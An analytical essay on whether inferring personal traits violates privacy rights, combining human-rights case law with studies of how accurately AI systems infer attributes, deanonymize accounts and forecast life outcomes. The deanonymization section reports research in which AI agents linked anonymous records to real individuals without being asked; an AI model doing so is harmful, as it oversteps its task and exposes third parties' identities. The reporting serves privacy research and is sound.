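A reporter who compares a mayor's salary with the price of the mayor's new house and concludes that somebody else paid for it doesn't need a statute to permit that inference. Neither does a doctor who notices a tremor in a patient's hand and suspects Parkinson's disease. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 17 as protecting people against private persons as well as officials, so if every inference were an interference with privacy, states would have to regulate reporters' conclusions too.

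The American legal scholar Bambauer (2014), in *Is Data Speech?*, argued that freedom of speech implies a right to create knowledge. Under this right, when a government deliberately stops somebody from learning something, courts should presume that it acted improperly and make it justify the restriction. Bambauer does not treat every trace of an event as speech, and the test is the government's reason for acting. A city that repaints a barrier after a crash is not censoring anyone, even if an expert could have worked out the car's speed from the streak of paint it left. Privacy laws restrict data because people can learn from it, so Bambauer argues that these laws must pass constitutional scrutiny.

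Bambauer gives the example of a law ordering the destruction of climate records that instruments collected automatically. Almost everyone would agree that such a law raises a free speech issue, even though no human wrote the records down. Courts have treated a journalist who takes notes differently from one who films the same event on a phone, which Bambauer thinks arbitrarily favours old technology.

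The main judicial support for this position comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont sold records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data miners turned the records into reports on the doctors' behaviour, which drug manufacturers used to tailor their sales visits. Vermont restricted the sale and use of the records for marketing. The justices struck the law down by six votes to three because it burdened particular speakers and content without sufficient justification. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), an appeal court had earlier upheld a similar law by comparing such information to a commodity like "beef jerky". The Supreme Court rejected the comparison and described facts as the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge.

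*Sorrell* is a narrower precedent than it may appear. It concerned records of doctors' prescribing habits, not the health of identifiable patients. Vermont's law also let others use the same records for purposes such as research, so it appeared to target one kind of speaker. The Court suggested that a state would have a stronger case if it allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as American law does for medical records.

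Bambauer's critics try to exclude data from free speech protection. Neil Richards treats personal data as a commodity, for example, and Tim Wu argues that computers have no constitutional rights. Bambauer replies that neither can explain how data differ from other factual expression that the law plainly protects, such as maps and almanacs. This reply is fair, but protecting data as speech does not decide whether a privacy law is valid. Bambauer accepts that governments may sometimes, or even often, justify privacy laws, for instance to let people live without constant surveillance. The argument therefore concerns the burden of justification and does not show that people lack a right to privacy against inferences.

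Bambauer also assumes that the data are accurate, but the claimant's scores may not be. The article defines data as fixed records of something that has happened, so a 0.64 chance of depression is closer to a hypothesis. A hypothesis may deserve as much free-speech protection as data, but the company that sells it cannot rely on the special value of established facts.

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information" and permits restrictions necessary to respect "the rights or reputations of others". Privacy is one of those rights, so a state may restrict an inference to protect it, but has to show that the restriction is necessary. The United Nations commentary of 1955 reports that delegates reached no clear understanding on whether seeking information should be subject to the same restrictions as imparting it. On reputation, they inserted "unlawful"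 before "attacks" in Article 17 to keep the clause from stifling public debate, and thought that truthful statements should not count as attacks. An accurate score would therefore probably not violate that part of Article 17, though it could still interfere with the person's privacy.

Because the housing agency is a public body, it can make little use of the free speech argument. Reporters, researchers and the company that sold the agency its model can make more use of it.

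### The people a prediction protects

Governments usually defend prediction by pointing to what it prevents. In January 2025, the British government introduced a bill that would require banks to help it find benefit claimants who appeared to break the eligibility rules. It expected the bill to save £1.5 billion over five years. The following month, US Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and complained about the cost of complying with the EU's data protection rules.

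The argument is more persuasive when it concerns other people's rights. The Covenant also protects life, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects health. A state that could predict a danger but chose not to might fail to protect people it had a duty to protect.

Hospital medicine offers a well-documented benefit. In *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on software that monitored the records of 590,736 patients at five American hospitals for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It identified 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, or about one death fewer for every 30 patients. The study was not randomised,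 so some of the difference may be due to cases in which sepsis was easier to recognise.

The software inferred a new fact about each patient without asking them, but Article 17 does not forbid that even on the broad reading. A public hospital that screens its own patients for sepsis has an obvious aim, and the clinician who checks the alert makes the individual decision that General Comment 16 calls for.

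Public benefit is therefore an argument about justification, and a state has to make it separately for each use. The sepsis figures do not show that a housing agency should estimate who is depressed. The British figure was a forecast of savings, and a saving does not prove that any particular claimant was rightly investigated. Governments also change their views on what counts as a sufficient benefit. Few would now defend interference for the country's economic well-being as the Greek delegate did in the 1960 debate, by noting that officials enforcing currency controls would sometimes have to interfere with people's correspondence.

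Even under a proportionality test, judges hear from people who object to a prediction but not from people harmed by the lack of one. The claimant can complain about her score, but a patient who dies because a hospital had no warning system will probably never know that one could have helped. The government, which is always the other party to a complaint, can argue on behalf of such patients, but only if it collects evidence about whom the prediction has helped.

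### Whether a broad right becomes a weak one

One argument for a narrow reading is that a broad one would soon leave the right with little force. If deriving a fact about someone's private life is always an interference, a teacher interferes with privacy by seeing a pupil fall asleep in class and guessing that there is trouble at home, and so does a social worker who notices unopened letters and suspects debt. No statute specifies in detail when they may make such guesses, so judges would have to find that states violate the Covenant thousands of times a day or apply the test more loosely. If they loosened it for the teacher, a security service could ask them to apply the same loose test to its profiles. On this argument, it would be better to confine the right to serious intrusions and enforce it strictly.

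The right has certainly grown. In *Privacy as human flourishing*, van der Sloot describes how the European Court of Human Rights first treated it as a freedom from state intrusion, then extended it to relations between private parties and later used it to protect personal autonomy. He finds that the Court has gone further still in most recent cases.

But expanding the right need not weaken it. In the Dutch DNA cases, the UN Human Rights Committee counted even a cheek swab as an interference and still applied the test strictly. Judges can also vary how strict they are, so they might accept a brief explanation for a routine inference about someone's address but require strong evidence for one about mental illness.

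Courts and treaty bodies can also decline to treat trivial acts as interferences. The European Court of Human Rights' *Personal data protection* (2024), a guide to its case law, treats the mere storage of data about someone's private life as an interference, much as OHCHR does. But it adds that the Court considers the context in which the authorities recorded the information when deciding whether private life is involved. The UN Committee's phrase "sufficiently intrusive" in G.T.V.B. implies a similar threshold.

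A threshold of this kind would exclude the teacher's guess, which she does not record or use against the pupil, but would cover a score that officials consult before deciding on somebody's training course. It could not depend on storage alone, because an agency could then avoid it by deleting each score after use.

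## How well AI systems infer personal attributes, and how often they are wrong

Several of the legal arguments depend on how accurate a system's guesses are. A state that relies on a fraud score has to show that the score helps to find fraud, and the argument that data are speech is strongest when the data are true. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such guesses for more than a decade, with results ranging from near certainty to no improvement on guessing the average. Accuracy depends heavily on whether a system infers something that is already true of a person or forecasts something that has not happened yet.

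### What 90% accuracy means

Suppose 5% of 100,000 people have some trait, such as an illness, and a system is 90% accurate both for people who have it and for people who do not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Do not have it | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,000 people it flags have the trait, so about a third of its flags (32%) are right. People without the trait outnumber the others by 19 to 1, and a tenth of the large group is more than nine tenths of the small one. Let *p* be the share of people who have the trait, *s* the share of them whom the system flags, and *c* the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. Then

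share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

If a system correctly flags 90% of people who have a trait and correctly leaves unflagged 90% of those who don't, the share of flagged people who have the trait depends on how common it is. That share is 90% for a trait that half the population has, 32% for one that 5% have, and 8% for one that 1% have. A company that advertises its product as "90% accurate" tells customers very little unless it also gives the base rate, which is the proportion of the population with the trait. For a trait that 5% of people have, a system that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate.

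A flag still raises the chance that a person has the trait from 5% to 32%. That may be good enough for a hospital where a nurse can check the patient in a few minutes, but it is a poor reason to stop somebody's benefits. For nine in ten flags to be right while the system still finds the same 4,500 people, it could wrongly flag only 500 of the 95,000 others, or about 1 in 190.

The housing claimant's depression score takes the base rate into account, because the agency counted how many volunteers with a record like hers reported depression. But the count is reliable only if the volunteers are typical of claimants. If depressed claimants were twice as likely as others to return the questionnaire, the true share among people with her record would be about 47% instead of 64%, and the agency could not tell this from its files.

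### Facebook Likes and photographs

The best-known early experiment on inferring private traits is Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. It studied 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook profiles and the pages they had "Liked", about 170 each. The researchers condensed the Likes into at most 100 summary measures and fitted formulas much like the housing agency's. They tested each formula on volunteers whose data had not been used to fit it.

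The formulas told African Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, gay men from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. They did worse at predicting whether a volunteer's parents had separated (60%, where random guessing would give 50%). Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page. The predictions relied mostly on popular pages that were only slightly more common among gay users, such as Britney Spears's, so avoiding explicitly gay pages would have done little to protect users' privacy.

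The 88% means that if one gay man and one straight man were picked at random, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88 times in 100. It doesn't mean that the model classified 88% of men correctly. An employer or a police force would start with a list of men, few of them gay. In the Facebook sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. A model of this quality could typically catch about 80% of gay men while wrongly flagging about 20% of the others. Among 10,000 men with the same 4.3% share, it would flag 344 correctly and 1,914 wrongly, so 15% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold would raise that percentage but miss more gay men.

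Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the profile field where users said whom they were interested in. Men who had not come out would have left it blank or given a false answer, and the inference could harm them most. The researchers warned that such a prediction could threaten a person's freedom or life even if it was wrong.

The results were weaker for characteristics that vary by degree. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual values would be perfect, and 0 useless. The Facebook models reached 0.75 for age but 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For personality, a meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of up to 0.43 for the incomes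 of 2,623 Americans, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between them. An advertiser can profit from such predictions even if they are wrong about most people, but they would be weak evidence of what one claimant earns.

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tested whether a classifier could infer sexual orientation from faces, using more than 35,000 photographs from an American dating site. Given one picture each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier picked the gay man 81% of the time, and 91% of the time with five pictures each. Human judges were right 61% of the time. Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that grooming played a part but also suggested that hormones before birth might shape the face.

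Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied with a survey of 8,000 Americans. Gay and straight respondents differed on average in whether they wore make-up, glasses or a beard, and men and women of different orientations tended to hold the camera at different angles. A classifier can pick up these differences from a dating photograph without learning anything about bone structure. Their reply makes it doubtful that the classifier would work on passport photographs, though it does not show that it failed on the pictures it had. It also suggests that much of what the classifier detected was how people chose to present themselves to possible partners. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) called tools that infer sexual orientation from a portrait "inherently prone to error".

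### What language models infer from writing

A large language model can infer personal attributes without the tens of thousands of volunteers the Facebook researchers needed to train their formulas, because it has already learned from a great deal of text how places, jobs and ages show up in what people write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine such models on 520 public Reddit profiles. The researchers first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles' 5,814 comments and noting eight attributes wherever they could infer them. In one of their illustrations, a user complains of waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", which points to Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

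GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the researchers' labels on its first guess 85.5% of the time. It was right on sex in 98% of cases, on location in 86%, on age in 78% and on income in 63%. The location result is more impressive than the sex result, since sex usually has two likely answers and location has thousands. The models worked about 240 times faster than the human readers, at a hundredth of the cost. After commercial software had removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

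These figures measure how often a model agreed with the researchers, who, unlike the model, could see which forums the users posted in and could search the web. No Reddit user confirmed the researchers' labels. The researchers scored only the attributes of which they were at least "quite certain", about two of the eight per profile, so the comments nearly always contained a usable clue. The experiment therefore does not show how often a model would invent an answer about somebody whose comments contained no such clue.

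Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that tried to draw out personal details. In 224 conversations with invented users who were instructed not to reveal those details, it guessed correctly 59% of the time. It guessed sex correctly 68% of the time, not much better than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

Newer models have shown the same unevenness in tests. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used invented material that combined text with images. Google's Gemini scored 99.82 out of 100 at inferring people's sex. At inferring their appearance, the Chinese model Qwen scored 1.28 from text alone and 33.93 with the images added, so it was still wrong about two times in three.

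*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) graded what chatbots stated as facts about their users. About 93% of statements about which languages a user spoke were rated highly accurate, compared with 58% for where the user lived and 50% for place of origin. GPT-4 had scored 93% on place of birth in the Reddit experiment. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Reddit researchers counted only cases in which a human reader could identify the answer.

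A model may not need to infer much from conversations about mental health, because people say a good deal outright in them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 invented conversations of this kind, and was right 76.5% or 94.3% of the time, depending on the measure. The invented conversations exaggerated how much people disclose. A mental health condition came up in 97.5% of them, and in 57.5% of the counselling conversations used for comparison.

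A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell writers' ages from short texts about happiness. The models misjudged the ages, expressed confidence that did not match their accuracy, and explained their choices without correcting the errors. With only three texts and no human judges for comparison, the study shows that such errors can be severe but not how common they are. Even so, an official who asked a chatbot to profile the claimant from her letters could not tell from its tone whether the profile was right.

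### Putting names to anonymous accounts

An inference about a person does more harm when someone can attach it to a name. In 2006, AOL published its users' search histories with the names removed, and around the same time Netflix did the same with film ratings. Outsiders identified some of the people in both datasets, but it took expertise and patience. Researchers have since tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can run searches and other software by themselves, make identifying people easy.

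Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both cases in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. Given only two film ratings, with errors deliberately added to the scores and dates, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right person among 1,000 Netflix users 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method, which experts had built by hand. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%, though both models were right more than 97% of the time with eight ratings. For AOL, the researchers chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. The 40 were promising cases from a pool of about 1.6 million, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL users were identifiable.

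In the same study, agents sometimes identified people without being told to. In a set of 20 constructed cases where the task was ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right individual in 16. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced this but made them worse at the task. An agency could therefore end up with names in a data set it bought as anonymous, even if nobody there asked for them.

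Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report the largest tests on current accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly, and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists in partly redacted interview transcripts published by Anthropic.

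The Hacker News users had chosen to be identifiable, and the researchers accept that such people are easier to find than someone who is trying to hide. In a separate test, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts and set the system so that 90% of its matches were right. It found 68% of the accounts when there were 1,000 candidates and 55% when there were 89,000. The researchers projected about 45% for a million candidates. People who wrote more were easier to find. When the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match them, they recovered 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

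Most of these tests also guaranteed that the right answer was available, which may not be true outside a laboratory. Suppose that only one account in ten has an owner the agent could find, and that the agent names the wrong person for 7% of the rest, about its rate of wrong answers on Hacker News. For every 1,000 accounts, it would name about 67 people correctly and about 70 wrongly. As with a test for a rare illness, the share of wrong matches depends on how many of the owners can be found at all. A person who is wrongly named may have to explain somebody else's posts.

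People can try to hide their identity from a chatbot company by sending their messages through a service that removes their account details. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company could still recognise them by comparing the messages with their past ones. Among about 30 programmers who used AI coding tools, the researchers recognised between 50% and 75% in at least one conversation. They recognised at most about 10% of general chatbot users. Software that rewrote the messages to disguise who wrote them made hardly any difference.

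In both cases the method also wrongly matched 10% of people who had no past messages on file. A company that used it on equal numbers of general users with and without past messages on file would therefore get at least as many wrong matches as right ones. On present evidence, a programmer who writes constantly about the same project has good reason to worry, much more than someone who occasionally asks for a recipe.

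### Forecasting how a life will go

Forecasts of what will happen to people have mostly been much less accurate than inferences about who they are. In 2020, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers gave 160 teams detailed data on several thousand American families, collected mostly through interviews between a child's birth and ninth birthday. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

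The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a method no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best result for grades was 0.19. For all six outcomes, the winning models did only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts chosen by an expert. Different techniques also tended to fail on the same families, which suggests that the errors came more from the families' lives or the data about them than from the algorithms.

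*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cautions against concluding that lives are inherently unpredictable, because larger data sets with better information might make predictions more accurate. Two of the Challenge's successors have since tested that possibility.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey but expanded the analysis to 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The typical gain over a formula using a single fact was 0.01. The researchers used standard methods on data from about 2,100 families, and they note that newer methods might do better.

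Height, weight, skin colour and household income were much easier to predict, with scores between about 0.5 and 0.6. These mostly change slowly or along a known path, so the outcomes closely resembled the data already on file. For height at 15, a prediction based only on the child's sex and height for their age at nine was almost as accurate as the full procedure.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using government registers that cover the whole population. The best model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who did not. Because only 15% of people had a child, just 55% of the model's positive predictions were right. A specially trained language model did no better than older methods, and training on more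 than about 100,000 cases improved predictions little.

A second group of teams worked with a survey of only 1,382 people that included a question about whether they intended to have children. Of the people their best model predicted would have a child, 91% did, though the model missed a third of all those who had one. The test group was small and contained more parents, but even after the researchers corrected for that, predictions from the survey were at least as good as those from the registers. A model that used only people's stated intentions beat most of the survey entries.

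The researchers also estimated the highest score any model could reach, given the role of luck in conception and pregnancy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this limit was between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, and the best model scored 0.59. Luck therefore explains only part of the model's error, and better data or methods could still remove some of the rest.

### Why an average says little about one person

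Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families in the American survey to find out why the predictions had failed. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood but later struggled at school, because her father died after the last interview the models could use and her mother became depressed. The best model predicted that a boy called Charles would average 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he got 1.75 in the term that counted, when he was taking online classes in the basement and playing video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

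The researchers divide the error of any forecast into two parts. Let *X* be everything on file about a child, *Y* the child's actual grade, and *f*(*X*) the predicted grade. E(*Y* | *X*) is the true average grade of all children with exactly the same file, and Var(*Y* | *X*) measures how much those children differ from one another. Averaged over all children,

(Y − f(X))² = Var(Y | X) + (f(X) − E(Y | X))²

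More cases or a better algorithm can shrink the last term, which is the error in estimating the group's average. Neither can shrink the variance, because it consists of differences between people with identical records. If two such children get 2.0 and 4.0, the best possible prediction for both is their average, 3.0, which is wrong by one point for each child. Collecting more facts can separate the two children, but leaves fewer people with each combination of facts to learn from.

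An insurer can tolerate this because it needs its predictions to be right on average over thousands of customers. The housing agency decides about one claimant at a time, and it can know precisely how many people with her record have committed fraud without knowing whether she has.

The variance can also affect guesses about present traits, but usually less. A person's home city or sex has had years to leave traces in what they write and buy. A future act depends on things that nobody could have recorded, such as a death in the family. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts to work better over very short periods, or where the previous value of an outcome is a good guide to the next. The sepsis software fits that description, since it looked for signs of an illness that was already developing.

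A guess about a trait is also easier to check than a forecast of what someone will do. A doctor's letter could rebut the claimant's depression score, but not a forecast that she will commit fraud. If the agency stops her benefit because of the forecast, nobody will find out whether she would have committed fraud. The worry about traits is often that the system is right about something private, while the worry about future acts is more often that officials will treat a weak guess as knowledge.

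### Scores that authorities have used

Laboratory results don't show what happens once officials rely on a score. In June 2024, *The Guardian* reported on figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained about a British government algorithm that flagged housing benefit claims as high risk for fraud or error. About two thirds of the claims it flagged over three years were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were investigated needlessly. The algorithm had performed much better in a pilot. About a third of its flags were correct, which matches the 5% example only by coincidence, since the government's base rate and error rates were different.

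Results in policing have been mixed. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica followed up more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS risk score after arrest. Of those rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years, but only 20% of those rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. Violent crime was rarer, which probably explains part of the difference. In 2023, The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, about where and when particular crimes would occur. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported.

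These audits count arrests, reports and the findings of investigators, which are not the same as crimes or fraud. If the police watch someone more closely because of a high score, that person is more likely to be arrested again, which makes the score look more accurate than it is. Undetected offences make it look less accurate, because a correct prediction then counts as a mistake. As with the frequent movers in the housing example, finding out how often a score is wrong would require equally careful checks on people with high and low scores.

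## Whether inferring a fact about a person interferes with their privacy

An accurate depression score may still intrude on the housing claimant's privacy, and lawyers disagree about when that happens. Suppose the agency recorded her missed appointments in January and ran its model over her file in March, and an official read the score in June before postponing her training course. The agency has collected data, generated an inference and used it. Each act that is a separate interference needs its own legal basis and justification. If only collection counts, a law that lets the agency keep a record of appointments is enough, and she has no complaint under Article 17 about what the agency infers from that record.

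Everyone in this debate accepts that collecting personal data can be an interference, and some philosophers who read the right narrowly count only collection. OHCHR also counts inference and use, since it holds that privacy covers information that "can be derived" about a person. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right to reasonable inferences and concentrate on how organisations draw inferences and rely on them. Scholars who want a right to identity care most about use, because that is when officials start to judge a claimant by a score.

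### What the police could learn from a sample

Police in England charged a boy known as S. with attempted robbery when he was eleven, and took his fingerprints and DNA. A court acquitted him. The police also took fingerprints and DNA from a Mr Marper after arresting him for harassing his partner, and the authorities later dropped the case. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *DNA Testing, Right to Private and Family Life and Limitations on Rights*, both asked the police to destroy the material, and the police refused.

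In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the British government's argument that merely keeping the applicants' DNA profiles and samples did not interfere with their private life. The government had said that a profile was only a sequence of numbers and that the applicants were really worried about what somebody might do with their samples in the future. The Court held that storing data about a person's private life is an interference whether or not anyone later uses the data. To decide whether data concern private life at all, however, judges should consider how the authorities process them and "the results that may be obtained".

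The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Britain had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, according to its press release, *Grand Chamber judgment S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The Court held that keeping cell samples is an interference because they contain information about health, even if the police extract only a little of it. Keeping DNA profiles was an interference simply because the police could use them to find relatives, however rarely they did so. The police could also estimate a person's ethnic origin from a profile, which made keeping it "all the more sensitive".

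The judges therefore considered inferences that nobody had yet drawn only as a reason why storage was an interference. They did not have to decide whether estimating someone's ethnic origin would be a separate interference. The claimant could use this reasoning to argue that her appointment records are more sensitive than they look, because a model can infer her health from them. The agency could reply that keeping the records is the only interference, and that the law permits it.

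The government also argued that fingerprints and DNA profiles contain no subjective commentary and so cannot change how anyone sees a person. The housing agency could not make this argument about a depression score, which is a judgement about the claimant and may well change how officials see her.

### An interference that grows by stages

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) considered the British intelligence services' bulk interception of cross-border communications. The government accepted that there had been an interference, but argued that the only meaningful one occurred when officials selected a communication for examination. The Court instead described a gradual process. The services intercept communications and keep them for a time, software searches them for selectors such as an email address, analysts examine the matches, and the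 services then keep, use or share the results.

The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the interference becomes greater with each one. Intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them is not "a particularly significant interference". The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines information about a particular person.

In 2018 a smaller panel of the same court had treated access to the data as a separate interference. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, for departing from that position. The change could matter to someone who challenges an inference, because a separate interference needs its own justification. When judges instead assess a gradual process as a whole, strong safeguards at one stage may make up for broad powers at another, as the Court accepted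 for the wide grounds on which British ministers could order interception.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Court still found that the British system violated privacy rights, because no independent body authorised the warrants, applications did not have to specify the categories of selectors, and staff could search for identifiable people without prior internal approval (Voorhoof, 2021).

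Running a model over claimants' files resembles the search stage, since software processes everybody's data before anyone reads the result. By analogy, computing the claimant's score would be an interference, though less serious than an official reading it. The analogy is imperfect because a search finds messages that already exist, while the model produces a statement about her health that was in nobody's file. If anything, this difference is a reason to take the computation more seriously.

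EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, urged the Court to stop distinguishing between the content of a message and the data about it, and to base protection on what can be inferred from the data. The Court required safeguards for both content and data but accepted that the rules for each need not be identical.

### A partner's name

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. Its ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the *O.T.* case began when someone was sanctioned for not filing a declaration.

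A reader can infer a man's sexual orientation from his partner's name if the name shows that the partner is also a man, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. EU law prohibits, with exceptions, processing data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, or data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The word "concerning" could imply that the rule does not cover data that only imply a person's orientation.

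The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a narrow reading of sensitive data in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). It noted that the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. Data that can disclose a person's sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction" are therefore sensitive data. The court also held that publishing the names of officials' partners was a serious interference with privacy, partly because the partners held no public post. Lithuania's ethics commission had said that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself, but the court did not accept a shortage of resources as a justification.

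The ruling did not require proof that any reader had made the inference. Taken literally, it would make much ordinary data sensitive, since a shopping list can hint at diabetes. The judges did not say how strong the link between the data and the inferred fact must be. A partner's name often leaves little doubt about a person's sexual orientation, whereas the pattern in the claimant's file was associated with a rise in the share of volunteers reporting depression only from about 21% to 64%. The ruling interprets EU law, so it is at most persuasive elsewhere.

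### A code in a donor's file

The claimant's closest precedent is the case of Laurent Drelon, because officials recorded something about him that he had refused to tell them. On 16 November 2004 he offered to give blood in the Paris region. At the medical interview he declined to say whether he had ever had sex with a man. The French blood service, a state body, turned him away and entered FR08, its code for men who had had sex with a man, in his file. When he tried again in 2006, he learned that the entry would remain valid until 2278. In 2016 he brought tests showing that he did not have HIV or hepatitis C, and the service rejected him again because of the old entry.

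In *Drelon v. France* (2022), a man who wanted to give blood declined to answer questions about his sex life, and the French blood service recorded him under a code for men who have sex with men. The European Court of Human Rights held that the entry, although only a code, contained explicit information about his sex life and presumed sexual orientation. The Court accepted that protecting people who receive blood was a good reason to keep records of rejected donors. But it found that this entry was "mere speculation", and that the authorities had to show that their data were accurate. The service could have recorded only that he had declined to answer, which was enough to refuse his blood. It had also kept the entry for too long. The Court found a violation and awarded him 3,000 euros. According to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case*, a decree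 of March 2022 removed sexual orientation as a ground for refusing donors, and the service may no longer collect data on it.

The judges described the violation as the collection and retention of data, although a doctor had presumed this fact and the service had not collected it from anyone. The ruling is therefore good authority that a state interferes with someone's privacy when it makes and records a presumption about their private life. However, France had accepted that it had interfered, so the judges heard no argument on the point.

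The housing agency would say its score rests on the volunteers' answers and so is not speculation. The woman could reply that the Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. The blood service used the entry to apply a rule to one man, so it needed facts about him. An agency that uses a score to decide about one woman's training course arguably needs facts about her too.

### The argument that inferring violates nothing

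The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1975 that one can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him". She also thought that people can waive the right through carelessness. In her example, a couple shout at each other with the windows open, and a passer-by who stops to listen behaves badly but does not violate their rights.

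The philosopher Jakob Mainz builds on Thomson's view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. His argument for the Inference Principle has roughly this form:

1. Knowing a fact about someone does not in itself violate their right to privacy.
2. A violation must therefore lie in how the knower came to know the fact.
3. If the knower obtained the starting information legitimately and reasoned correctly from it, every step was legitimate.
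4. The inference therefore violates nobody's right to privacy.

Mainz models his argument on Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that any distribution of goods that arises by just steps from a just starting point is itself just. In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith did not want him to know. In another, a data scientist whose neighbour talks endlessly about his pickup truck trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that truck tend to vote Republican. Mainz thinks that neither Tom nor the data scientist violates anyone's privacy.

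The principle permits less than it seems to. If Tom had tricked Smith into mentioning the dialysis, he would have obtained the information illegitimately. Mainz also concedes that companies may have obtained much of the personal data they hold illegitimately, and that someone may use a permissible inference wrongly. The principle covers at most what the housing agency did in March and does not justify postponing the training course in June.

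### The argument that nobody waives a right by accident

In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when a tweet suggested someone was struggling. It did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It withdrew the app nine days after the launch, following an angry response.

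Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use this case to argue against Thomson:

1. The right to privacy gives people a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others.
2. People lose the protection of this right over a piece of information only if they waive it, and nobody can waive a right unintentionally.
3. Someone who discloses one fact without realising that another follows from it does not intend to disclose the second.
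4. The right therefore still covers the second fact.

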